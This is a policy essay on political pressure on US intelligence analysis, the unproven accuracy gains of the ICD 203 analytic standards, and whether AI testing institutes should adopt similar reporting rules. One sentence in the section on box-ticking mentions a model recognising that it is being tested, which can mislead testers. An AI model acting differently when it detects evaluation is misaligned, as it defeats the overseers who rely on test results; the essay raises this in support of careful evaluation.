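CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request* points out that officials can have legitimate as well as political reasons for requesting a new assessment, such as having new information or thinking that the analysts answered the wrong question. In this case the council revised its assessment but kept the conclusion, and ODNI released it in early May. Just Security reports that Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy within days. Her deputy chief of staff called them "Biden holdovers" and said they had been "politicizing intelligence". By June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Gabbard had also added layers of approval for reports that several agencies write together. Extra reviewers can catch mistakes, but they can also delay or soften unwelcome findings.

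### The 19 withdrawn reports

On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 reports from the past decade. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, had picked them out of hundreds, and an internal review led by the CIA's deputy director had agreed. The CIA (2026) said the reports did not meet tradecraft standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration". It released redacted versions of three reports, on women in violent white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. The contraceptives report dates from July 2020, during Trump's first term.

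O'Neill, who used to review items for the President's Daily Brief, read all three reports and found clear judgments, cited evidence and no policy advice. He argues that a report's subject is no evidence of bias, because analysts follow the questions that policymakers ask. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, defends the analysis in the report on white extremism. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chair, objected to who had made the decision. His office's statement, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), describes the board's members as political appointees and argues that such judgments belong to intelligence professionals.

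The standards can support both sides, as one sentence in the 2015 report shows. Fox News quotes the report as judging that Middle Eastern governments' tough stance "probably" came from conservative public opinion and competition with Islamists, and was hindering American efforts to support LGBT rights. The sentence can be defended under ICD 203, which requires analysts to explain what their findings mean for the officials who read them, because supporting those rights was American policy in January 2015. Ratcliffe's defenders could reply that the writer had adopted the policy's aims. A later administration with the opposite policy will find it much easier to call the sentence political.

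The CIA did not explain publicly which standard each report had violated or which passages were at fault. The agency also did not mention its own ombudsman in the announcement, although the ombudsman's job includes deciding whether analysis is politicized.

### The CIA's survey

The yearly survey can pick up pressure that nobody reports. In July 2026 Shane Harris of The Atlantic described the latest results, which the CIA had not released. In the opening of his article, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*, Harris wrote that the number of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis had "gone up significantly" since Trump returned to office. He relied on several people familiar with the survey who spoke on condition of anonymity.

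Many of the comments were about Gabbard, who had recently left office. Respondents objected to the dismissals over the Venezuela assessment. According to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026), they also objected to her decision to revoke the clearances of more than three dozen current and former officials. Yet according to Al Jazeera's summary of the article, *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, most respondents were satisfied with their direct managers, who they said still protected the independence of analysis. A CIA spokeswoman told Harris that the agency remained committed to independent analysis.

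It is unclear how many people answered, which matters a lot because the survey was voluntary. Suppose 100 of 1,000 analysts are worried. If 60% of them respond but only 20% of the others do, the CIA gets 60 worried answers out of 240, so a quarter of analysts appear worried when only a tenth are. The survey could also understate worry if frightened analysts decided that even an anonymous form was too risky. A rise from one year to the next is more informative than a single figure, but only if the same kinds of people respond each time.

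The survey also measures how much political influence analysts believe there is, which may differ from the actual amount. It would be more useful if the ombudsman also asked about events, such as whether anyone had asked the analyst to change a judgment without offering new evidence. Congress could then compare the answers with the number of formal complaints. The law Congress passed in December 2025 requires surveys beyond the CIA, so it may soon have more to compare.

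### Exposing bias or providing cover

These cases may show that the standards exposed analysts who had let their politics into their work, or that they gave officials a respectable way to justify punishing conclusions they disliked. Betts observes in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that partisans on both sides now call the agencies seriously politicized, so the accusation alone is weak evidence. It helps to ask whether the critic named a standard and showed how the work violated it, and whether the penalty fits the fault.

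By that test, the first reading fits Zulauf's report best. He matched particular conduct to particular standards and criticized people with different politics. The CIA's review of the Russia assessment also named specific faults. But O'Neill argues that Ratcliffe's claim of "manipulated" intelligence went well beyond the review's findings, and a criminal investigation of John Brennan, the CIA's director in 2016, went further still.

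The dismissals after the Venezuela assessment fit the second reading. The assessment's conclusion was upheld when it was reviewed again, and Gabbard's office did not publicly explain how the two officials had breached ICD 203. She may have had reasons she did not disclose. But an analyst who saw only the public record would conclude that an unwelcome finding could lead to dismissal, however careful the work.

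The 19 reports are harder to judge because 16 of them remain secret. The three that the CIA released presumably include some of its clearest examples, yet they are weak evidence of political bias. The reports are also hard to judge because ODNI's evaluators grade against tradecraft standards that do not include independence from politics. That is a separate analytic standard with no equivalent scale, so a report could earn top grades on every tradecraft standard and still be accused of political bias.

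The CIA could test its claim by mixing the 19 reports with others on similar subjects, removing the dates and authors' names, and asking several evaluators who did not know the board's choices to look for political bias. If they mostly picked out the same 19, the board was probably right. The CIA should also include reports that suit the present administration, to check whether the board applied the same standard to those.

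### CAISSI and UK AISI

CAISSI, the American center that tests AI models, may now face similar pressure with less protection. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

CAISSI also had no permanent leader. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director. Meanwhile, the center had stopped publishing its reports on individual AI systems. Some critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

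The story contains no evidence that anyone has changed a test result. A small center with no permanent head might stop publishing because too many people had left, its work had become secret, or someone had told it to stop. But outsiders can no longer tell which reason applies. When the center publishes nothing about a model, the model may have done well, done badly or never been tested.

UK AISI is not formally independent either. Its ministry also promotes Britain's technology industry, and ministers control the institute's budget. The Civil Service Code does protect its staff, by requiring officials to base their advice on evidence and letting them complain to an independent commission. The institute's main practical advantage is that it still publishes regularly, so outside experts can notice if a result disappears or a claim isn't supported by the test.

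Ministers can also benefit from alarming results. Prime Minister Burnham read out the institute's warning that AI might outpace human control while calling for international action. There is no sign that he or anyone else asked the institute to strengthen the warning. But a government that wants new powers, a bigger budget or a treaty has a motive to ask for stronger warnings, just as one that wants investment has a motive to ask for reassurance.

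### An ombudsman for an AI institute

Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the testers write, "The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a network with no human defenders." One official, worried about investment, proposes "The model failed in most attempts." Another, who wants tougher laws, proposes "The model can attack a company network without human help." Both proposed sentences are true but misleading. The first makes the danger sound small, although an attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). The second leaves out the seven failures and the lack of human defenders.

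An ombudsman could deal with both in the same way, by comparing the proposed sentence with the test records and asking what evidence justified the change. This would be easier than in intelligence work, because the institute has a full record of what the model did. If the testers and the official disagreed about the result itself, the ombudsman could recommend that a second team repeat the test.

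Pressure over what to publish is harder to detect. If an official blocks the two most worrying reports out of twenty, the other eighteen may be honest and still give a false picture. The institute could prevent some of this by recording each test in advance, with a date by which it will publish the result or explain why it cannot. The ombudsman could then report every missed date to a legislative committee, whether the missing result was worrying or reassuring. Staff should also log any contact with outside officials about unpublished results, because an informal arrangement like the one at CAISSI may otherwise leave the ombudsman with no record to examine.

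The pressure may also come from the testers themselves. Like the China analysts in 2020, they could hold back a finding because they disliked what the government would do with it. A tester who worries about AI might withhold a reassuring result that could weaken support for regulation, while one who opposes regulation might play down an alarming result. The ombudsman should therefore accept complaints about colleagues as well as managers and ministers.

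An ombudsman could not decide how dangerous a model is, make a company hand one over, or force a minister to publish. An ombudsman at the American center could have asked in April why its director had lost his job within days, but could not have reinstated him.

Whom the ombudsman reports to would matter a great deal. Curlee proposes that Congress give the intelligence ombudsman the protections of an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside a government department. The ombudsman would report directly to the oversight committees, and nobody could remove them without advance written notice. An AI institute's ombudsman could have the same terms. These would help, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without the 30 days' notice the law already required.

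At a small institute, it would also be hard to hide who had complained. The ombudsman could help by inspecting some reports at random. If staff complain about 5% of reports, and the ombudsman examines those plus a random quarter of the rest, only about 17% of the examined reports will have drawn a complaint (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25)). A call from the ombudsman would then give a manager no good reason to suspect anyone of complaining.

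## Whether the reforms made intelligence more accurate

Nobody knows whether ICD 203 has made American intelligence more accurate, because nobody has scored comparable judgments from before and after 2007. Researchers have scored several large sets of forecasts by analysts and officials, and the results range from excellent to worse than answering 50% every time. But no study has compared analysts who followed the directive with those who did not.

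The reforms could have produced clearer reports, better compliance with the standards, or more accurate judgments. Only a comparison of judgments with later events can show whether accuracy improved. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the agencies resist that comparison and prefer to evaluate analysis through critical review.

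### What a proper test would need

A proper test would score judgments from before and after the reform in the same way, on questions of similar difficulty, and include a comparison group whose rules did not change. Suppose the average Brier score of American analysts fell from 0.22 before 2007 to 0.18 afterwards, an improvement of 0.04. If an allied agency with unchanged rules improved from 0.21 to 0.19 on similar questions, about half of the American gain probably came from something that helped both, such as a more predictable world. Only the other 0.02 could be due to the directive.

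The comparison group is especially important because Congress ordered the reforms after two notorious failures. Agencies that have just had an unusually bad few years will probably do better in the next few, whatever rules they adopt.

The difficulty of forecasting questions is hard to measure. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that a weather forecaster can get a good Brier score much more easily in Phoenix, where the weather varies little, than in St. Louis. They recommend rating the difficulty of questions before anyone knows the answers, since events look more predictable in hindsight. Even then, the raters have to estimate how hard each event will be to predict.

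Parts of such a test exist. Researchers have scored 99 forecasts from American reports written after 2007. For earlier years, Nicholas Miller analyzed 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates. According to Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Miller found that the judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. That improvement would support ICD 203 only if it sped up after 2007. Most estimates stay secret for decades, so outsiders can score few recent ones.

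The comparison group is the hardest part to find because ICD 203 applied to every American intelligence agency at once, and allies such as Britain, which had also been wrong about Iraq, may have changed their own methods. The best candidate is a Canadian unit. Researchers have scored its forecasts from 2005 to 2011, but nobody has published scores for a matching set of American forecasts from those years.

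### How a vague analyst can look better

Without scores, people tend to judge analysts by their memorable mistakes, which favors those who never make definite forecasts. Suppose two analysts cover the same country for a year. One gives probabilities, while the other writes that each event "could" happen, which readers take as 50%.

| Event | Happened? | Clear analyst | Squared error | Vague analyst | Squared error |
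|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President stays in office | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | "could" | 0.25 |
| Budget passes | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | "could" | 0.25 |
| Oil exports continue | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | "could" | 0.25 |
| Currency loses a tenth of its value | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | "could" | 0.25 |
| Strike spreads to the ports | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | "could" | 0.25 |
| Opposition joins the cabinet | No | 70% | 0.49 | "could" | 0.25 |
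| Border closes | No | 20% | 0.04 | "could" | 0.25 |
| Foreign troops arrive | No | 20% | 0.04 | "could" | 0.25 |
| Central bank governor resigns | No | 20% | 0.04 | "could" | 0.25 |
| Protesters storm parliament | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | "could" | 0.25 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.146** | | **0.250** |

The clear analyst has two embarrassing misses, and after the attack on parliament someone will probably ask why the analyst called it unlikely. The vague analyst can point to having written that protesters could storm parliament. Yet the clear analyst scores much better, because eight of the ten forecasts gave readers useful information.

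But clear forecasts are not always accurate. An analyst who gave either 100% or 0% every time and was right on seven of the ten would score 0.30, worse than the vague analyst. The reports would still be clear and could earn good grades for compliance.

### Canadian analysts who used numbers

The best published scores come from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten, such as 1/10 for the chance that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months. These numbers appeared in internal versions of the reports but not in the finished ones. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later determined what had happened.

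The analysts put 94% of the events on the correct side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074. Using the events' overall frequency as every forecast would have produced a worse score of 0.240. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

When the analysts' probabilities were off, they were usually too cautious, especially on difficult or important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme afterwards, for instance by changing 75% to 90%, corrected most of this. The adjustment reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts, since it would make overconfident forecasts worse.

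The researchers left out forecasts that they could not score cleanly, but the analysts' good results don't depend on these exclusions. About 16% of the forecasts had no number, usually because the analyst had written something like "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097. Adding the ambiguous ones instead raised it to 0.090.

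However, the questions may have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers note that more than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts were nearly certain and right. Almost all the forecasts covered less than a year, and the best volunteer teams in a forecasting tournament got similar scores over similar periods. Experts classified 55% of the Canadian questions as "harder", but only after the events, and Tetlock and Mellers question what the experts were comparing them to.

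A larger follow-up answers part of this objection. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 whose wording they could translate into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again too cautious. Forecasts in the reports' key judgments were as good as forecasts overall, which counts against the idea that easy side questions had raised the scores.

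These results show that professional analysts can forecast well and that an agency can track their accuracy for years. They provide little evidence about the effect of ICD 203, which did not bind the Canadian unit. Managers reviewed the forecasts, colleagues often commented on them, and the analysts had to defend them to skeptical readers. Any of these could have improved accuracy, and the researchers had no earlier period without them for comparison.

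### American reports and the prediction market

American reports did much worse in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), which scored 99 forecasts from 41 reports. The reports dated from October 2012 to May 2014, and some of the agencies' leading experts on each topic had contributed. Because the forecasts were in words, five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability each forecast implied. Most questions had only two or three readers.

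The researchers put the same questions to the agencies' classified prediction market, where participants use points to buy and sell shares in possible events and the price serves as the group's probability. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from the outcome, counted as 100% if the event happened and 0% if it didn't. The probabilities that readers drew from the reports were 42 points away.

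Both the reports and the prediction market were poorly calibrated, the reports more so. When a report implied a chance of 60–80%, the event happened only a third of the time. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened. The reports had a Brier score of 0.252 (lower is better), about the same as answering 50% every time, and the market scored 0.188. Giving every event a 0% chance would have scored about 0.18. Nobody could have known beforehand that so few events would occur, but both the reports and the market seem to have overestimated the chance of change.

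The market also had newer information, since the questions were usually posted at least a month after a report came out. That probably does not explain its lead, which was 17 points when the delay was shortest and less than 2 points when it was longest. If newer information had been the reason, the lead should have grown with the delay.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that the readers gave their own forecasts before they read the reports. A reader who has just written down 60% may be influenced by that figure when judging what a vague report implies. The readers' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they attributed to the reports. Although each reader worked alone, these forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with a Brier score of 0.194. Mandel concludes that the study neither establishes nor rules out an advantage for the market.

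In *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) argue that two forecasts of the same events should correlate even if one did not influence the other. For example, a person's own guesses about Toronto's temperature each month would correlate with the figures they copied from a weather website, even if they copied them perfectly. Lehner and Stastny therefore compared each reader's own forecasts with other readers' interpretations of the reports. The average correlation was 0.26, against 0.43 when both came from the same reader. They estimate that readers' own views account for about 12% of the variation in their interpretations.

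Lehner and Stastny also note that they meant to score the reports as readers understood them. This is sensible for officials, who can only act on what a report seems to mean, but it combines clarity with accuracy, because a good forecast in vague language can get a bad score. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. Some of this disagreement may have come from the questions, which were often more specific than the reports. Even so, the result is poor for clarity more than five years after ICD 203 took effect, though ODNI had not yet added numerical ranges to its probability terms.

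Readers still seem to have learned something from the reports' explanations, even when they rejected the conclusions. In 37 cases, a reader changed their forecast in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and in 32 of these the new forecast was more accurate.

All 41 reports date from after 2007, so they cannot show whether ICD 203 changed accuracy. An earlier study by Lehner and colleagues, which used a similar method on unclassified reports, found a calibration error of 0.018 on an index where zero is perfect. The reports in Stastny and Lehner's study scored 0.097 on the same index. Stastny and Lehner had no clear explanation for the difference but suspected that their questions were unusually hard. If the choice of reports and questions can change the result fivefold, a comparison of reports from before and after 2007 that did not account for that choice could easily show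 an improvement that never happened.

### Analysts and volunteers

A popular claim is that "superforecasters", the most accurate volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, beat intelligence analysts by 30% without access to classified information. The project had recruited thousands of people for a forecasting tournament sponsored by the intelligence agencies' research arm. In 2015 Goldstein and colleagues compared the volunteers' forecasts with those of the analysts' prediction market.

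The project's best method of combining forecasts had an error score about a third lower than the market's. But *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such studies, attributes part of this lead to how the forecasts were combined. The project weighted the volunteers' forecasts with an algorithm, which worked better than a market with few trades. When the volunteers used their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. In an online discussion of the review, Oliver adds that the comparison covered 139 questions and was not about superforecasters, who were a fraction of the volunteers.

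The comparison suggests that access to secrets gave the analysts no large advantage on these questions. It also supports combining forecasts carefully. But it doesn't test ICD 203, because an analyst who trades on a market doesn't have to describe sources, state assumptions or consider alternatives. A market price also isn't an analytic product, so even an inaccurate price is weak evidence of the quality of the agencies' reports.

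### Overconfidence among national security officials

Friedman's study is much larger, but it measures the quick judgments of people who mostly read intelligence or act on it. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were attending advanced military education programs. They made 63,130 judgments on questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

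The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They still tended to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

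Participants who used American intelligence terms instead of percentages were also overconfident. The statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time, while ICD 203 now defines that term as 95–99%. A fixed vocabulary can make an analyst's confidence clear to readers without preventing overconfidence.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. This gives some support to ICD 203's standard on alternatives, because analysts who consider several explanations together may be less likely to overrate the first one.

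Randomly chosen participants spent about two minutes reading a briefing that said earlier groups had been overconfident. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not read it (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The participants who read the briefing still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Each participant took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

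Friedman notes that his surveys measured intuition rather than finished analysis. The difference between these officials' scores and the Canadian analysts' score of 0.074 may not be due to training and review, because the Canadians forecast events in their own field and had time to think, while the officials answered 30 to 40 questions on a wide range of subjects. The study shows a serious problem for analytic standards to correct, but it does not show whether ICD 203 corrects it.

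### What officials and critics claim

Former ODNI officials often describe the reforms as a success. In December 2024 the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published a special issue for the twentieth anniversary of the 2004 act. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the writing of ICD 203, titled his article "From Mandate to Results: Restoring Confidence and Transforming Analysis". David Shedd, another former ODNI official, was more reserved and titled his article "Intelligence Reform: A Glass Half Full".

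The foreword warns that the contributors are "generally advocates" of the act and that no critics contributed. It also leaves open whether the act achieved its goals. Fingar's earlier claim that analysis was "getting better" rested on grades, which are evidence of compliance with the standards, not of accuracy. Restored confidence would be welcome, but officials can trust a report more even if its judgments are no more accurate.

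John Gentry, a former CIA analyst, argued in 2015 that ODNI had not improved analysis. He may be right, but the lack of accuracy scores from before and after 2007 weakens his conclusion too, because a critic cannot tell whether the reforms failed or had benefits that nobody measured. Skepticism is still reasonable, since the agencies claimed that analysis had improved and have the classified reports that could test that claim.

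In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock suggest that current practices may be reducing the quality of analysis, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test. Poor compliance makes it harder to tell whether the reforms improved accuracy. If analysts seldom use the ICD 203 probability scale, as the former analyst in The Cipher Brief reports, the accuracy of their assessments would be almost no evidence of whether the scale works.

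### Ukraine in 2022 and Kabul in 2021

People who argue about the reforms often cite single cases. A defender can cite the months of warnings American agencies gave before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A critic can cite the collapse of the Afghan government in 2021, which came sooner than the agencies expected.

Neither case shows what analysts would have concluded under the old rules. The warning about Ukraine drew on excellent information about Russian troops and plans, so its accuracy may be due more to collection than to analysis. It was also only one of several judgments about the war. Many American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly, so whether Ukraine counts as a success depends partly on which judgment is assessed.

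Even a fair choice of cases would provide little evidence. Suppose that improved agencies get such judgments right 80% of the time and unimproved agencies 70%. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that the agencies have improved should raise it to 53% after one success, then lower it to 43% after one failure. These changes are small, even though the two judgments are among the best known in recent years.

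Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because people remember surprises and disasters more than the many times analysts correctly said that nothing would happen. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser report that many scholars and officials think critics of the agencies generalize from a handful of cases. They add that nobody can check whether this complaint is fair, because the agencies do not systematically score their estimates.

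### A test that ODNI could still run

ODNI could take forecasts from reports written before and after 2007 and have experts establish what happened. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of *d*, it would need about 16 × *s*² / *d*² forecasts in each group, by a common rule of thumb, where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual scores. The standard deviation for Stastny and Lehner's reports was about 0.27. At that level, ODNI would need about 470 forecasts from each period to detect an improvement of 0.05, and about 2,900 to detect one of 0.02, which is close to what Friedman's two-minute briefing achieved. Adding a comparison group would double the number needed in each group.

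Old reports are also hard to interpret, and more forecasts cannot fix that. Someone who reads a 2002 report on Iraq today knows what happened later, and may therefore read more or less certainty into the wording. If the report used no fixed probability terms, ODNI would have no reliable way to determine what its authors meant.

A trial with new forecasts would avoid this. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the prediction market and to analysts who work in the usual way, with some analysts using the seven ICD 203 terms and others using numbers. ODNI could test other rules similarly, for example by randomly choosing half of a group of teams to write a source summary statement for every report while the rest continued as before. If both halves answered the same questions, the difficulty would be equal and the trial would need fewer forecasts.

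ODNI should measure the three results separately. It could ask several readers what probability each report implies, have evaluators grade the reports without knowing which team wrote them, and calculate Brier scores for the analysts' own probabilities once the outcomes are known. If the summary statements made readers agree more about the implied probabilities but left the Brier scores unchanged, ODNI would still have a good reason to require them, but it couldn't claim that they make analysts more accurate.

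## Whether AI institutes should adopt the standards

Nobody has shown that ICD 203 makes judgments more accurate, so an AI institute would have to adopt it for other reasons. The best reason is that officials could compare the institute's judgments and see what they are based on. Critics can reply that scientists already have better ways to achieve this, and that rules written for secret sources would slow testers down and make weak findings look solid.

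### The case for the whole package

Suppose the British institute writes that a new model "could meaningfully assist" attackers, while the American one writes that it poses a "moderate" risk. A minister who reads both reports can't tell whether the institutes disagree. If they had given probabilities for the same event, say 20% from the British institute and 40% from the American one, the minister would know that they disagreed. The reasons given in each report would then show whether the difference came from the tests or from assumptions about attackers.

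Intelligence agencies may soon assess the same models as AI institutes. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that American agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced AI. Their finished reports must already follow ICD 203. If the institutes followed different rules, officials could not easily compare their assessments with those of the agencies.

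The rules also depend on one another, which is a reason to adopt them together. An institute can explain a change of judgment only if its earlier judgment was definite. If it wrote in both January and June that the latest model "could help" a skilled attacker, its estimate might have risen from 10% to 60% without any reader noticing. An institute also needs to state its grounds for a probability, so that readers who doubt the figure can examine them.

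ICD 203 applies the same requirements to reassuring claims as to alarming ones. A finding of "no evidence that the model can do this" may only mean that nobody looked very hard. Five failed attempts prove little, since a model that succeeds 45% of the time would fail all five about one time in 20. Testers would have to describe the testing behind such a finding, just as they would describe the basis for a warning. A company that thinks the institute alarmist and a campaigner who thinks it complacent could therefore both support the rules.

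An institute could adapt the directive to its own work. ODNI lets each intelligence agency add standards suited to its own mission. The *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) report describes a meeting where experts compared how American agencies, companies, universities and allied governments put the standards into practice.

### Publication, box-ticking and speed

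The most basic objection is that ICD 203 addresses a problem AI institutes mostly don't have, which is that readers can't examine the evidence themselves. Intelligence analysts describe their sources because their readers cannot meet the informant or listen to the intercepted call. An AI institute can publish its questions, its software and a full record of what the model did, which is more useful than a description because other scientists can repeat the test. Researchers in other fields already have rules for such work. Medicine has the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials, and many social scientists preregister their studies by publishing the plan before collecting the data.

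In practice, AI testing is less open than this suggests. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may be too dangerous to publish in full. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such tests, but notes that even a very detailed report may not let others repeat the results, because the model version, the supporting software or the test itself may be private. It recommends that developers show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Readers of that statement, much like readers of an intelligence report, have to rely on a judgment without seeing all the evidence behind it.

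Repeating a test also confirms only what happens in the test. It can't show whether criminals will use the model in the next two years. The objection therefore applies to measurements, for which an institute should follow scientific rules and publish whatever it safely can, but not to the inferences and forecasts that officials most want.

Staff may also follow the rules instead of thinking. Van Gelder saw this risk in ODNI's grading, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that independent audits of AI companies could become a "checkbox exercise". The danger may be greater with AI because testers keep discovering new ways for a test to mislead them. ICD 203 has no item on whether a model recognized that it was being tested, and someone who has worked through the whole list may stop looking for problems.

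The objection that writers can follow standards mechanically applies to some rules more than others. A writer can meet a general duty to "explain uncertainty" with a stock sentence. A writer who must give a probability for a dated event, or name a result that would change that probability, will find it much harder to avoid committing to something a colleague can dispute. The objection is a good reason to leave out the rating scale, which invites box-ticking, but a weak reason to leave out the rules on writing.

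Speed is a more practical problem. An institute may get only a few days with an unreleased model, and the company may change the model soon afterwards. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". If several agencies had to agree on every line, as they do for a National Intelligence Estimate, the report would often be out of date by the time it was published.

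Intelligence analysts write overnight notes under these standards without line-by-line agreement. Once the tests are finished, writing down a probability and the grounds for it takes little time. Testers can write part of the report before they receive the model, including which results would change their minds. An institute should therefore drop line-by-line agreement, have one independent colleague read each report, and include any dissent in it.

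An AI institute that adopted the standards would still need a way to deal with findings that go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer apply. An institute could write, "This assessment covers the version we tested on 3 March. It lapses if the company gives the model access to the internet." ICD 203 has no such rule, so the institute should add one.

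### The AI scorecard and misplaced trust

The objection that the standards lend authority to weak evidence is harder to answer. A report with probabilities, source notes and alternatives looks rigorous, and readers may trust it more than they should. Experiments with an AI version of ICD 203 suggest this can happen.

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a checklist for AI tools that help people analyze information, such as software that summarizes thousands of news reports. A team of officials and private-sector specialists developed it in 2019, in a program supported by ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security. Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* that the output of such tools should meet the same standards as human analysis. They suggested a template in which the software gives a probability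 and its sources in one sentence and states its confidence as a percentage in the next. This separates probability from confidence, as ICD 203 requires, but a reader who sees "70% likely" and then "80% confidence" may well wonder what the second number means.

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) scores AI systems from 0 to 3 on each of the nine tradecraft standards. For sourcing, evaluators check whether users can see where the data came from and how credible it is. A tool that summarizes documents scores well on separating evidence from judgment if it links each summary to the reports behind it. It scores poorly on considering alternatives if it offers only one summary when the data are thin or contradictory.

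The paper scores three existing systems as illustrations. One, which matches chat messages to objects in video, gets 17 of 27 possible points. It scores 0 for alternatives, which the paper considers acceptable because the system's users have to act in real time. A broader analysis platform gets 25. It gets the top mark for argument because it uses "high-order Bayesian methods". None of the reasons given for any score mentions how often a system was right. Yet the paper concludes that a new user who saw mostly good ratings "could reasonably trust that the tool would meet their needs".

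In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested the scorecard by building two tools, each with one version designed to score well and another designed to score badly. In the first experiment, 146 airport security officers used face-matching software to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The high-scoring version displayed more information, including the software's confidence level. In the second, 23 Department of Homeland Security analysts used a summarizing tool to look for a terrorist plot in news reports from an invented city.

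An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two versions.

| | Face matching: high-scoring version | Face matching: low-scoring version | Summaries: high-scoring version | Summaries: low-scoring version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' scorecard total (9 to 36) | 26.5* | 21.0 | 27.8* | 19.9 |
| General trust in the tool | 4.62* | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance on the task | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

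The officers reported more trust in the high-scoring face-matching software on one questionnaire, but a second showed no significant difference. They were not significantly more accurate with the software, and they took about two seconds longer on each pair. There was also little reason to trust it, since it was right only about 56% of the time on a set of difficult photographs, barely better than chance.

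The analysts found the high-scoring summarizing tool more credible and less risky to use, but their reports were slightly worse. With groups of only 11 and 12 people, that difference could easily be chance. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which describes how to design software around the scorecard, adds that analysts needed about ten more minutes with the high-scoring version. Salehi and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether the scorecard is connected to appropriate trust.

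An institute could not use MAST to report how dangerous a model is, because the scorecard rates tools that analysts use. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about written reports. Friedman and his co-authors found that officials became more cautious when they received numerical forecasts, which counts against the objection. But the objection still holds, because better explanations can increase trust without improving performance.

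An institute could reduce the danger by publishing its record next to its forecasts. A sentence such as "Of the 40 events we gave a 60–80% chance, 22 happened" would show readers that the institute has been somewhat overconfident. A new institute should say that it has no record yet.

### What four other methods would add

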